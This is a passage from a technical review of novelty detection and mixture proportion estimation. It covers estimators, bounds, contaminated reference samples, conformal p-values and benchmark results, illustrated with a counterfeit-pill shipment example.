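Suppose that every pill in a shipment is counterfeit and that the counterfeiter reproduces A's weights almost perfectly, except that no counterfeit falls within one tiny interval, which contains one in a million of A's pills. These counterfeits are proper novelties, because genuine pills occur in the interval and counterfeits do not, so π is 100%. But there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 genuine pills would all miss the interval too, so a genuine shipment would produce practically the same data.

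An upper confidence bound that is valid for every distribution must cover the 100% in this example, so it must also equal 100% for almost every genuine shipment. Blanchard and colleagues used this argument to prove that no useful distribution-free upper bound exists if the nominal distribution has events of arbitrarily small positive probability, as every continuous distribution does. They compare this to significance testing, which can reject a null hypothesis but never confirm it. A useful upper bound is possible if the data can take only finitely many values, like the four weight classes.

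The example also rules out a universal rate of convergence. Since the data look the same for π = 0 and π = 100%, the average error of any estimator must be close to 50 percentage points or more in at least one of the two cases. Someone who ignored the data and always answered "50%" would do no worse. This is true at any sample size, because a larger sample only requires a smaller interval. (Blanchard and colleagues state a weaker limit, which works out to 17 points.)

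Yet they also constructed an estimator that converges to π for every pair of distributions with proper novelties, though it is impractical because it has to search through too many possible regions. The two results are compatible because the sample size needed for a given accuracy depends on the distributions and can be arbitrarily large. Guaranteeing a rate of convergence requires a stronger assumption. According to Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, the error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample, if some region free of novelties contains at least a fixed fraction of the nominal data. They call this the anchor set condition.

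### Subtracting the nominal data with a kernel

Ramaswamy and colleagues developed a method that avoids this search. The basic idea is to subtract nominal data from the unlabeled distribution until the remainder is no longer a possible distribution. If the share of novelties were 1/λ, they would have to follow λPX − (λ − 1)P0. In the shipment, λ = 5 would make the frequency of light pills among the novelties 5 × 49% − 4 × 60% = 5%, which is possible. With λ = 6, the frequency would be −6%, so a share of one sixth is too small.

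For images or other complex data, one cannot check every frequency. The method instead uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. It represents each distribution by the average similarity of its items to every possible item. These representations behave like points in space. Increasing λ moves a point along the line from P0 through PX toward P1. The point's distance from the set of possible distributions is zero until it reaches P1, at λ = 1/π, and grows after that. With finite samples, the method approximates the set by all weighted averages of the observed items and looks for the λ at which the distance starts to rise steeply.

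The proof requires a function, built from the kernel, whose average is close to its minimum for novelties and higher by some margin for nominal data. If the average for novelties equals the minimum exactly, the error shrinks as 1/√n. The constants are very large, though. For π = 10% and a margin of 0.5, the theorem for the recommended version gives no guarantee at 95% confidence until each sample has about four million observations. In the experiments, the method matched or beat its competitors on five of six data sets with totals of 400 to 3,200 observations.

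The algorithm searches only up to λ = 10, so its estimate of the novelty share is never below 10%. A user who expects a smaller share has to raise this limit.

### Best-bin estimation

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, first train a classifier to distinguish reference data from unlabeled data, and then work only with its scores. For each threshold c, let q_0(c), q_1(c) and q_X(c) be the fractions of nominal, novel and unlabeled items that score above c, where high scores mean "nominal". Then

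q_X(c)/q_0(c) = (1 − π) + π × q_1(c)/q_0(c).

The smallest ratio is the estimate of 1 − π. This applies the lower bound of Blanchard and colleagues to the thresholds of a single score, since q_X is R_X and q_0 is 1 − R_0.

The estimate is accurate in large samples if there are nominal items but no novel ones above some threshold. Garg and colleagues call this a pure bin. If the bin contains 20% of the nominal items and 1% of the novel ones, the method underestimates π by a twentieth of its value. Higher thresholds may give purer bins but leave fewer items. The method therefore chooses the threshold with the lowest upper confidence limit for the ratio, using data held out from the classifier's training. With 10,000 items per sample, the margin in this limit is about 6 percentage points for a bin containing half the nominal data and 30 points for a bin containing a tenth. Such errors may be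 tolerable when π is 50%, but a share of 5% can go undetected.

The classifier can also cause errors, because a large neural network can memorize the nominal items in the unlabeled sample and give them low scores. To counter this, Garg and colleagues alternate between estimating π and training the classifier further. Before each round of training, they remove the estimated number of nominal items from the unlabeled training data, starting with those that look most nominal. The next table gives the average errors in percentage points when the true share was 50%.

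| Data and classifier | Alternating method | Best bin alone | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in two groups, ResNet | 2.6 | 9.1 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10 in two groups, simple network | 22.5 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| Dogs and cats, ResNet | 7.8 | 17.6 | 33.1 |
| Digits 1 and 7, simple network | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 0.8 | 1.1 | not tested |

The kernel method does not use a classifier, so its CIFAR-10 result is the same in both rows. The figures for the best bin alone are optimistic because the researchers used true labels to decide when to stop training. The simple network's result on CIFAR-10 illustrates how much the method depends on a classifier that can separate the classes. Best-bin estimation is still used, for example in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026).

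### When novelties are not proper

In some applications, there is good reason to think that the unknown component contains part of the known one. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues describe one such application in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023), the search for radioactive cesium with a gamma-ray detector. The reference sample comes from cesium, and the unknown component is background radiation, which covers all the energies that cesium emits. The usual estimators then overestimate the share of cesium, even with unlimited data.

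Zhu and colleagues showed that a little extra knowledge solves the problem. For any x that occurs in nominal data,

1 − π = (probability that an unlabeled item at x is nominal) × pX(x)/p0(x).

If a laboratory finds that 48 of every 49 light pills in the shipment are genuine, the genuine share is correctly calculated as 48/49 × 49/60 = 80%. Their algorithm uses such information to discard some unlabeled items at random, applies any existing estimator to the rest, and multiplies the estimated nominal share by the fraction of items kept. Knowing only an upper limit on the probability also helps, and in theory it never increases the large-sample bias. In tests that deliberately violated irreducibility, the algorithm reduced the average error in 38 of 40 experiment-estimator combinations. For simulated gamma-ray data, the kernel method's error fell from 16.3 to 4.2 points.

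An earlier approach by Yao and colleagues moves some unlabeled items into the reference sample and needs no extra knowledge. Zhu and colleagues proved that its practical version overestimates π when the novelties are proper.

Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, replace irreducibility with an assumption of conditional independence. Suppose that weight and diameter are independent among counterfeits, and that both averages differ from those of genuine pills. For each candidate π, one can subtract the nominal data as in the kernel method and calculate the covariance of weight and diameter in the remainder. This covariance is zero at the true π. Setting it to zero gives a quadratic equation, which can have a second, false solution that a different pair of features may rule out. The estimate is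 approximately normal in large samples, and Hirose and colleagues derive its variance.

The researchers tested the method on four data sets after relabeling a fifth of the nominal data as novel. Its average errors were 1.3 to 5.3 points, lower on each data set than those of three estimators that rely on irreducibility or a stricter condition. This comparison favored the new method because the researchers had also resampled the features to make them independent. On two real data sets with naturally independent pairs of features, the errors were 1.8 to 5.0 points, but they needed labels to find those pairs.

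One can test this assumption with two unlabeled mixtures. In simulations with 2,000 items in each mixture, the test detected a correlation of 0.2 within a class 99% of the time and raised a false alarm 4% of the time. Hirose and colleagues know of no comparable test for irreducibility. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) makes π identifiable in a third way, by restricting the form of the density ratio.

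### Tolerating contamination or detecting novelties

If the novelty share π of a batch is at most ε, the batch's distribution lies in Huber's ε-neighborhood of P0, because it gives each point at least 1 − π times its nominal probability. A test that limits false alarms to 5% over the whole neighborhood therefore flags such a batch at most 5% of the time, however strange the novelties look and however large the batch is. If 5% of the readings are "very heavy", the data are the same whether the scale sticks or the pills are counterfeit.

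The conflict is worse if contamination can also make a batch with novelties look pure. Suppose the pharmacist wants to tell a shipment of only A's pills from one in which 20% are B's. The total variation distance between A and B is 0.6, so the distance between the two shipments is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. By the earlier formula, the neighborhoods meet at ε = 0.12/1.12, or about 11%, so contamination at little more than half the novelty share makes the test impossible.

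Blanchard and colleagues' lower bound gives a test of the hypothesis π ≤ π0 for any chosen π0, which rejects the hypothesis when the bound exceeds π0. If π is the smallest share of novelties that fits the data, this hypothesis is the same as Huber's neighborhood of P0 with ε = π0. Setting π0 = 0 gives the classical two-sample problem of detecting any difference between the reference and unlabeled distributions. Choosing a larger π0 makes explicit what share of novelties the user is willing to ignore.

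If π ≤ π0, the detector that flags 2% of nominal data flags on average at most 0.02 × (1 − π0) + π0 of a batch. This limit is 2% for π0 = 0, 6.9% for π0 = 5% and 11.8% for π0 = 10%. If the detector flags 100 of 1,000 items, the pharmacist can conclude that π exceeds 5%, but not that it exceeds 10%. Shares just above π0 are hard to detect. For π0 = 5% and a true share of 6%, a detector that catches every novelty flags 7.9% of the batch, and the test needs about 6,000 items to detect the excess 90% of the time. A detector that catches only 80% of novelties flags 6.7%, which is below the limit, so no amount of data is enough to detect the excess.

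Statisticians have used the same kind of tolerance to check whether a model fits. Tests of fit typically reject any model once the sample is large enough, because no model is exactly right. In *On approximate validation of models*, del Barrio, Inouzhe and Matrán (2019) test whether the data fit a contamination neighborhood of the model, and show that both error rates fall exponentially for sensible deviations from that neighborhood. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) describes a two-sample test that allows an adversary to replace a share ε of the sample, and raises its rejection threshold in proportion to ε. Here ε limits the actual number of bad observations in each sample, whereas in Huber's model that number varies by chance.

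### From the novelty share to the false discovery rate

Someone who has to inspect the flagged items may care less about the false alarm rate than about the fraction of flagged items that are nominal. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of this fraction over repeated samples, counting it as zero when the detector flags nothing. A closely related quantity, the marginal FDR, divides the expected number of false flags by the expected number of all flags:

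marginal FDR = (1 − π)R_0/(1 − R_X).

One can estimate everything on the right-hand side except π, and a lower bound on π gives an upper bound on the marginal FDR. For the detector that flags 2% of nominal and 10% of unlabeled data, the marginal FDR is at most 20% without any information about π. The bound π ≥ 8.2% lowers this to 18.4%. The improvement is greater when novelties are common. If the detector instead flags 45% of the unlabeled data, π is at least 44%, and the upper bound falls from 4.4% to 2.5%.

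Blanchard and colleagues also give a version for finite samples. With 10,000 observations in each sample and the same margins as before, the 18.4% becomes an upper limit of 37%. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, because an error of 1.4 percentage points is large relative to a rate of 2%.

A low false discovery rate may be impossible to achieve. In the shipment with 20% counterfeits, medium pills are the most likely to be counterfeit, but 57% of them are genuine, so no detector based on weight can have a marginal FDR below 57%. A false alarm rate of 5%, by contrast, is always possible. A method with a target FDR of 10% should report in this case that the target is unattainable.

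The FDR comes from multiple testing, where researchers test thousands of hypotheses at once, for example whether each gene is more active in one group of patients than in another. Each test gives a p-value, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if its null hypothesis is true. The p-values are therefore an unlabeled sample with a known P0, and π is the share of false null hypotheses. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) reduces complex data to classifier scores and applies estimators from multiple testing to them. AdaDetect, a later novelty detector, also learns its scores from reference and unlabeled data, and it limits the FDR.

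A user may instead want to know how many novelties a particular group of items contains. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives a lower confidence bound on this number that holds for all groups at once, so the user can choose the group after seeing the data. If the bound is 80 for a group of 100 suspicious pills, the pharmacist can conclude at the chosen confidence level that at most 20 are genuine.

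## Proofs and simulations when the reference sample is contaminated

The detectors and estimators for unlabeled data compare the unlabeled sample with a reference sample that is assumed to be purely nominal. In practice, a reference sample often contains a few unnoticed novelties. For example, the pharmacist's stock of "genuine" pills may include counterfeits of the same kind as those in the shipment. Let ε be the share of novelties in the reference sample and π, as before, their share in the unlabeled sample.

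### The ratio between two impure samples

The reference data now have the density (1 − ε)p0 + εp1, and the unlabeled data have the density (1 − π)p0 + πp1. Dividing both by p0 and writing r for the clean likelihood ratio p1/p0 gives

unlabeled density / reference density = [(1 − π) + πr] / [(1 − ε) + εr].

The derivative of this expression with respect to r is (π − ε)/[(1 − ε) + εr]². If π > ε, the observed ratio rises with r and ranks observations correctly. If π = ε, the two samples have the same distribution and the ratio is 1 everywhere. If π < ε, the ratio falls as r rises, which reverses the order, and a detector trained to separate the samples flags the most ordinary data first.

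Even when the order is right, the observed ratio cannot exceed π/ε, because a feature that occurs only in novelties still occurs in the reference sample and can be at most π/ε times as common in the unlabeled one. The table shows the effect for the pills of producers A and B when B's pills make up 20% of the shipment and 5% of the reference sample. The last column gives Huber's clipped ratio for a contamination level of 5%.

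| Weight class | Clean ratio r | Shipment/clean reference | Shipment/impure reference | Huber's clipped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Heavy | 3.75 | 1.55 | 1.36 | 3.75 |
| Very heavy | 20 | 4.8 | 2.46 | 5.5 |

The observed ratio flattens gradually as r grows, whereas Huber's ratio is cut off at sharp bounds. It covers half of its range by r = (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 here, and never becomes completely flat. It therefore creates no ties, and with unlimited data the contamination does not make the ranking worse.

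The saturation at π/ε occurs because the contamination comes from P1, so unlike clipping, it doesn't protect against contamination from other sources. If 6% of the reference pills come from a third producer who makes only heavy ones, heavy pills are 0.92 times as common in the shipment as in the reference sample, and medium pills are 0.99 times as common. The detector then ranks medium pills above heavy ones, although heavy pills are much stronger evidence for B.

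With finite samples, the loss of contrast matters even when the order is right. Let A be a detector's false alarm rate and D its detection rate. The shares that it flags in the two samples differ by

(unlabeled share flagged) − (reference share flagged) = (π − ε)(D − A).

The factor 1/π from the clean case thus becomes 1/(π − ε). At π = 10%, an error of one percentage point in this difference changes the estimate of D − A by 10 points with a clean reference sample and by 20 points when ε = 5%.

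### Mutual contamination models

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, treated the same situation as a problem of wrong labels. Each of two classes contains some examples of the other, in unknown and possibly unequal proportions. Later papers call this a mutual contamination model. They assumed that the two proportions of wrong labels add up to less than 1. Here those proportions are ε in the reference sample and the nominal share, 1 − π, in the unlabeled sample, so the condition is ε + (1 − π) < 1, or ε < π.

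The motivating example comes from nuclear safeguards. A neutron detector also responds to gamma rays, but the two produce pulses of different shapes. Learning to tell them apart requires samples of both. A strong gamma-ray source gives a nearly pure sample, though it always includes a few background neutrons. A pure neutron sample can't be obtained, because the fission that produces neutrons also produces gamma rays, which may account for about half of the pulses.

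They proved that every likelihood ratio test between the clean distributions is also a likelihood ratio test between the contaminated ones. A threshold of 1 stays the same, but any other threshold shifts by an amount that depends on ε and π. A detector tuned on contaminated error rates is therefore still a likelihood ratio test for the clean distributions, but its threshold is generally wrong. They cite a proof by Menon and colleagues that the unweighted average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate is the only error measure that avoids this problem whatever the proportions. This measure is safe because, by the identity for the flagged shares, maximizing the difference between those shares also maximizes D − A.

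For any other goal, the user has to know ε and π. Let a be the smallest value of the observed density ratio and b the largest. If r comes arbitrarily close to zero for some observations and grows without limit for others, then a = (1 − π)/(1 − ε) and b = π/ε. Solving for the two shares gives

ε = (1 − a)/(b − a) and π = bε.

For example, if the ratio ranges from 0.825 to 6.67, the reference sample contains 3% novelties and the unlabeled sample 20%. The requirement on r means that the novelties are proper and that, conversely, the nominal data contain no hidden share of novelties. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues call this mutual irreducibility. The pills of A and B violate this condition because up to a twentieth of A's output could pass for B's. For the example in the table, the formulas give 8.2% and 20.2% instead of 5% and 20%.

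The formulas then describe the purest pair of distributions that could have produced the data. The paper proves that only this solution meets four requirements, including that it exists for any two different samples and that a tiny change in the true proportions never makes the estimates jump.

*Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2017) extends the theory to any number of sources, such as several shipments that mix pills from several producers in unknown proportions. Without further conditions, infinitely many sets of producers fit the data if at least two shipments differ and one contains pills from every producer. For discrete data, the paper's main condition is that each producer makes a kind of pill that no other producer makes.

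### A threshold set on impure data

A common way to set a threshold is to flag the highest-scoring 5% of the reference sample. Suppose that 3% of that sample are novelties and that 90% of these score above the threshold. The flagged novelties then make up 2.7% of the sample, which leaves 2.3% for flagged nominal points. Since nominal points make up 97% of the sample, the true false alarm rate is 2.3/97, or about 2.4%, instead of the intended 5%. The threshold is too high, so the detector misses novelties that a correctly placed threshold would catch.

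The loss is small at 5% but grows quickly for stricter limits. The next table assumes that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, that novelties score 3.26 higher on average, and that future novelties resemble those in the reference sample.

| Alarm rate set on the reference sample | True false alarm rate | Detection rate | Detection rate with a clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
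| 5% | 2.4% | 90% | 95% |
| 2% | 0.15% | 62% | 89% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 33% | 83% |

Suppose a share ε of the reference sample consists of novelties, and the user allows alarms on a share α of that sample. The flagged novelties cannot make up more than α of the sample, so the detection rate is at most α/ε. With α = 1% and ε = 3%, no score can detect more than a third of the novelties.

Contamination can also raise the false alarm rate, but only slightly. If the 3% of points that are contaminating all score below the threshold, the 5% above it are all nominal, and the true false alarm rate is 5/97, or 5.15%. In general, the rate is at most α/(1 − ε), even if an adversary chooses the contamination, as long as the adversary cannot influence the score.

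A user who knows both shares can undo the distortion. The true false alarm rate equals

[π × (reference share flagged) − ε × (unlabeled share flagged)] / (π − ε).

With π = 20%, the detector in the first row flags 19.9% of the unlabeled data, and the formula gives back the 2.4%.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns the score of any detector into a test with a guaranteed false alarm rate. As Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, one first trains the score on separate data, then applies it to n fresh reference points and to the new point x. If high scores indicate novelty, the p-value is

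p(x) = (1 + number of reference points that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

If 2 of 99 reference pills score at least as high as a new pill, its p-value is 3%. The test flags the pill when p is at most α. If the pill is nominal and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking with the n reference pills, so the test flags it with probability at most α. This holds for any score and any nominal distribution.

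The guarantee holds on average over reference samples, but a user usually has only one. With 999 reference points and α = 5%, the actual false alarm rate varies between reference samples with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen fraction of reference samples, such as 95%.

All new points are compared with the same reference sample, so their p-values are correlated. The correlation between any two is only 1/(n + 2), where n is the size of the reference sample, but the effect accumulates over many points. Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into one test of whether a batch contains any novelties, gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of 5% when the reference sample is large and the batch is three times its size. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg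 procedure still keeps the false discovery rate, averaged over reference samples, at or below a chosen level q. The procedure sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the points with the k smallest p-values.

All these proofs assume a clean reference sample. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what happens otherwise. If the sample contains n0 nominal and n1 novel points, the false alarm rate is at most

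α − [n1/(n0 + 1)] × (1 − α − F),

where F is the average share of the contaminating points that score at or below the threshold. For 970 nominal and 30 novel points, α = 5% and F = 10%, this gives the same 2.4% as before. The test is conservative whenever F is below 1 − α, that is, whenever the detector flags contaminating points more often than it is supposed to flag nominal ones. That is a weak demand on a detector, and the test was conservative on all nine data sets that they tried.

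### Cleaning with a few labels

Deleting the highest-scoring reference points lowers the threshold too far, because some of them are nominal. Bashari and colleagues propose to have an expert label the m highest-scoring points and to delete only the confirmed novelties. They proved that the false alarm rate then stays close to α or below it if m is at most α(n + 1) and the sample contains many nominal points. With 50 labels and α = 1%, the limit on m requires at least 4,999 reference points. The usual proof for conformal p-values does not apply here, because it relies on a symmetry between old and new nominal points that is broken when points are chosen by their scores.

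They compared the options on six pairs of image data sets, with CIFAR-10 as nominal data and α = 1%. The table gives averages over the six pairs, with detection rates relative to those with the uncleaned reference sample.

| Reference sample | False alarms at ε = 1% | Relative detection at ε = 1% | False alarms at ε = 5% | Relative detection at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 0.8% | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |
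| 50 highest scores labeled | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Highest scores deleted | 1.7% | 1.66 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| All novelties removed | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Deleting the highest scores catches the most novelties, but only because it raises up to 3.6 times as many false alarms as allowed, even though the researchers deleted exactly as many points as there were novelties. Labeling 50 points recovers most of what a perfectly clean sample would give. Labeling a random subset of 50 points instead, and using only the nominal ones as the reference sample, catches no novelties, because the smallest possible p-value is then about 1/51, which is above 1%.

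Contamination does less harm at α = 3%. With ε = 5%, a clean sample raises detection by 45% instead of 96%, as expected from the limit α/ε. On space shuttle measurements, with ε = 3% and α = 2%, 40 to 50 labels brought detection almost to the level reached with a clean sample. The method became less effective as contamination rose because the researchers had also contaminated the training data, which weakened the detector, so it put fewer novelties among the points to be labeled.

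### Latent outlier exposure

Contamination thus harms both the threshold and the learned score. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, a 2026 comparison of eleven detectors, separates the two effects by contaminating the training data but setting the thresholds on clean validation data.

*Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the most influential remedy for the learned score. It builds on outlier exposure, in which Hendrycks and colleagues train a detector with known examples of novelties. In the latent version, the novelties are hidden in the training data, and the algorithm must estimate which examples they are.

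The method needs two loss functions that pull in opposite directions. In a simple version, a neural network maps each input to a point. The loss for nominal data is the squared distance from a fixed center, and the loss for novelties is one divided by that squared distance. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Rank the training points by their nominal loss minus their novelty loss, and label the top share ε as novel.
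2. Adjust the network slightly to reduce the nominal loss of the points labeled nominal and the novelty loss of those labeled novel.

A "soft" variant allows for uncertain labels by giving the suspected novelties an equal mixture of both losses. After training, the nominal loss alone is the score, since future novelties may differ in kind from those seen in training. If each step lowers the total loss, the procedure converges to a local optimum, but the labels there are not guaranteed to be correct.

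The next table compares the AUROC, in percent, of one type of detector when training ignores the contamination, repeatedly filters out suspected novelties, or uses latent outlier exposure.

| Data and contamination | Ignored | Filtered | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 85.0 | 89.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| MVTec (industrial products), 20% | 89.4 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
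| Surveillance video, 10% | 85.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 86.8 |
| Surveillance video, 30% | 66.6 | 69.3 | 56.8 | 71.5 |

Clean training data gave 95.7 on CIFAR-10, 94.7 on Fashion-MNIST and 97.4 on MVTec, so the method recovers most of the loss on the first two. On video, the hard version did worse than ignoring the contamination. After it labels an ordinary frame as novel, training pushes that frame further from the center, which can reinforce the mistake. The soft version was the best of the four on every line except Fashion-MNIST. It also had a higher F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection rate) than filtering on 25 of 30 tabular data sets with 10% contamination.

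The user has to supply ε, but a rough guess was enough on CIFAR-10, where an error of five percentage points lowered the hard version's AUROC by at most 1.4 points.

On some of the tabular data sets, contaminated training data even gave better results than clean data. Latent outlier exposure learns from the contaminating fraction, in effect treating ε as the share of novelties in the training data. The experiments suit this approach because the contamination on the two small-image data sets came from the same classes as the test novelties, and on MVTec and the tabular data sets Qiu and colleagues made it by adding noise to the test novelties themselves. The benefit should be smaller when future novelties differ from the contamination.

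### Later training methods

Le, Patra and Ben Taieb (2023), in *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators*, replaced the guessing of labels with a subtraction. They assume a few labeled examples of both classes and a known ε. The average loss over the nominal part of the training data then follows from

(1 − ε) × nominal average = overall average − ε × average over novelties,

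where every point is scored as if it were nominal. The labeled novelties supply the last term. In small samples the difference can turn negative, which encourages overfitting, so one version of the method replaces negative values with zero. The subtraction is correct only if the labeled novelties are typical of the hidden ones.

Several newer methods do not require ε. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, leave the trained detector unchanged and correct its output. They multiply f(x), the density the detector learned from contaminated data, by exp(T(x)/β) and rescale the result. T(x) is outside evidence that x is normal, for example from a general model of images and text, and β controls its weight.

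They proved that the correction brings the density closer to the nominal one, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, exactly when the average of T/β over nominal data exceeds log Z, where Z is the average of exp(T/β) under f. This condition is stricter than it may seem. Suppose that ε is 5% and that the evidence divides the density of every novelty by ten. The correction helps if the evidence does the same to 2% of nominal points, but it moves the density further from the nominal one if the evidence does so to 5% of them. A user without clean data cannot check the condition. Even a perfect nominal density would give only a detector of low-density points.

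Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, clean the data before training the detector. They briefly train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs, on the contaminated data and record how similar each reconstruction is to its original over the first rounds of training. These records tend to be unusual for novelties, so an ordinary outlier detector can pick them out, and the method deletes whatever it flags. Across 8 detectors and 10 data sets, cleaning improved the F1 score by 11.2% on average. The researchers accept that some rare nominal points are deleted too. That may be harmless for training, but a threshold set on the cleaned data would be too low, as it was when Bashari and colleagues deleted the highest scores.

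Other recent work also makes use of the contaminating examples, as latent outlier exposure does. *IMPACT* (2026), a method for time series, estimates how much each training example influences the model and relabels suspicious ones as anomalies. Its performance rose with contamination on two data sets, although here too the contaminating examples came from the test anomalies. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) treats ε as unknown and uses a very small set of labeled anomalies and some synthetic ones.

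Such experiments often use high contamination levels. Patra and Ben Taieb note that studies typically test levels up to 20%, whereas the median share of anomalies in 57 benchmark data sets of images and text was 5%.

### Contamination inside the nominal range

Filtering and robust losses work by finding points that fit badly, so they fail when the contaminating points fit well. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) demonstrated this with a data set on concrete strength. The task was to predict the strength at 28 days from the composition. The contaminating samples were concrete at most 7 days old, which is weaker, and the researchers removed the age from the data. The young concrete has ordinary compositions and only moderately low strengths, so no single sample stands out.

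They compared the usual squared error with two robust losses. Huber's loss grows only linearly for large errors, which limits each point's influence much as clipping limits each likelihood ratio. Tukey's loss gives very large errors no influence. With 60% contamination, the test error was 0.76 for squared error, 0.77 for Huber's loss and 0.95 for Tukey's. Tukey's loss did worst because its cutoff for extreme errors depends on the typical error, which the contamination had inflated.

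At 60% contamination, the contaminating samples are the majority, and no method could tell from the data alone which group is the intended one. The problem also occurs at lower levels. A robust loss limits the influence of each point, but a fixed share of points with moderate influence in the same direction still causes an error that more data will not remove.

Gligić and Farahi use expert labels to correct for contamination. Every point in the contaminated sample has a rough score between 0 and 1 for belonging to the target group, and an expert checks a random subset. Suppose the scores of 1,000 pills add up to 700, giving an estimate of 700 genuine pills. Among 100 checked pills, the scores add up to 72, but only 60 are genuine. The scores are too high by 12 per 100 pills, so the corrected total is 700 − 120 = 580. Their method applies the same correction to the sums in a kernel-based distance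 between distributions and trains the model to minimize that distance. Because the checked points are a random sample, the corrected sums are right on average, however poor the scores are.

With a fifth of the concrete samples checked, the test error at 60% contamination fell to 0.58. In a simulated regression with clustered outliers, the average error in the estimated line was 0.89 with Huber's loss, 0.17 with only the checked points, and 0.11 with the correction, even though the scores had an AUROC of only 0.66.

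These experiments concern prediction and image generation, and the method assumes a separate clean sample for comparison, so they do not directly measure novelty detection. For novelty detection, the choice of which points to check would also matter. In a sample of 1,000 with ε = 3%, checking 50 random points finds one or two novelties on average, while checking the 50 highest-scoring points can find most of them. But checking only the highest scores misses novelties inside the nominal range, because the detector gives them low scores, and finding these requires random checks.

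## Experiments on tabular data and physical measurements

In theory, a detector that learns from an unlabeled sample does at least as well as a density threshold given enough data, but the threshold could still do better with only a few hundred observations. Blanchard and colleagues compared the two on 18 public data sets.

### Eighteen data sets with two known classes

The data sets were made for ordinary classification and have between 2 and 300 features. Blanchard and colleagues treated one class as nominal and the other as novel. They used the nominal training examples as the reference sample, which ranged from about 60 to 2,900 points, and left out the novel ones. Half of the test data served as the unlabeled sample, and they measured AUROC on the other half. They set π to 50%, 20%, 10% or 0 by discarding points of one class, and averaged the results over 100 random partitions of each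 data set (20 for two of them).

The density threshold used a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every reference point and adds the curves up. The unlabeled-data method estimated the densities of the reference and unlabeled samples in the same way and used their ratio as its score. Three hybrids enlarged the unlabeled sample by 10%, 50% or 100% with uniformly distributed points. Cross-validation set the width of the curves without using test labels.

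The next table gives the AUROC for five of the data sets and the average over all 18. The density threshold does not use the unlabeled sample, so its AUROC is the same for every π.

| Data set (features) | Density threshold | Unlabeled data, π = 50% | π = 20% | π = 10% | π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere (34) | 0.256 | 0.926 | 0.695 | 0.618 | 0.520 |
| Splice (60) | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |
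| Waveform (21) | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| Banana (2) | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.540 |
| Heart (13) | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.716 | 0.852 | 0.752 | 0.698 | 0.510 |

On the ionosphere data, the density threshold does much worse than chance because the novel points tend to lie where nominal data are dense. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.744, but a user without labels has no reason to reverse it. On the heart data, the density threshold works well, and the unlabeled sample is very small, with about 28 nominal points and three novelties at π = 10%.

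The unlabeled-data method beat the density threshold on 14 data sets at π = 50%, on eight at 20% and on seven at 10%. Those last seven all have at least 20 features. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the assumption that novelties are uniformly distributed fails as the number of features grows. But most of the seven also have large unlabeled samples, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of features from that of sample size.

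The decline in AUROC as π falls is consistent with the theorem, in which the possible loss of detection grows as 1/π. Between π = 50% and π = 10%, that factor rises fivefold, while the average AUROC falls from 0.35 to 0.20 above chance. The theorem bounds the worst loss at a fixed false alarm rate, and for a different algorithm, so these results do not test the 1/π rate. The method can still detect novelties well when their share is small. On the mushrooms data, it reached an AUROC of 0.995 at π = 10%, with more than 100 novelties in the unlabeled sample.

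### What the hybrids recover

The hybrid with half as many uniform points as unlabeled ones had an average AUROC of 0.846 at π = 50%, 0.785 at 20%, 0.741 at 10% and 0.698 at 0. At π = 0, where there are no novelties to learn from, it closed about nine tenths of the gap between the unlabeled-data method and the density threshold. At π = 50%, its AUROC was less than 0.01 below that of the unlabeled-data method.

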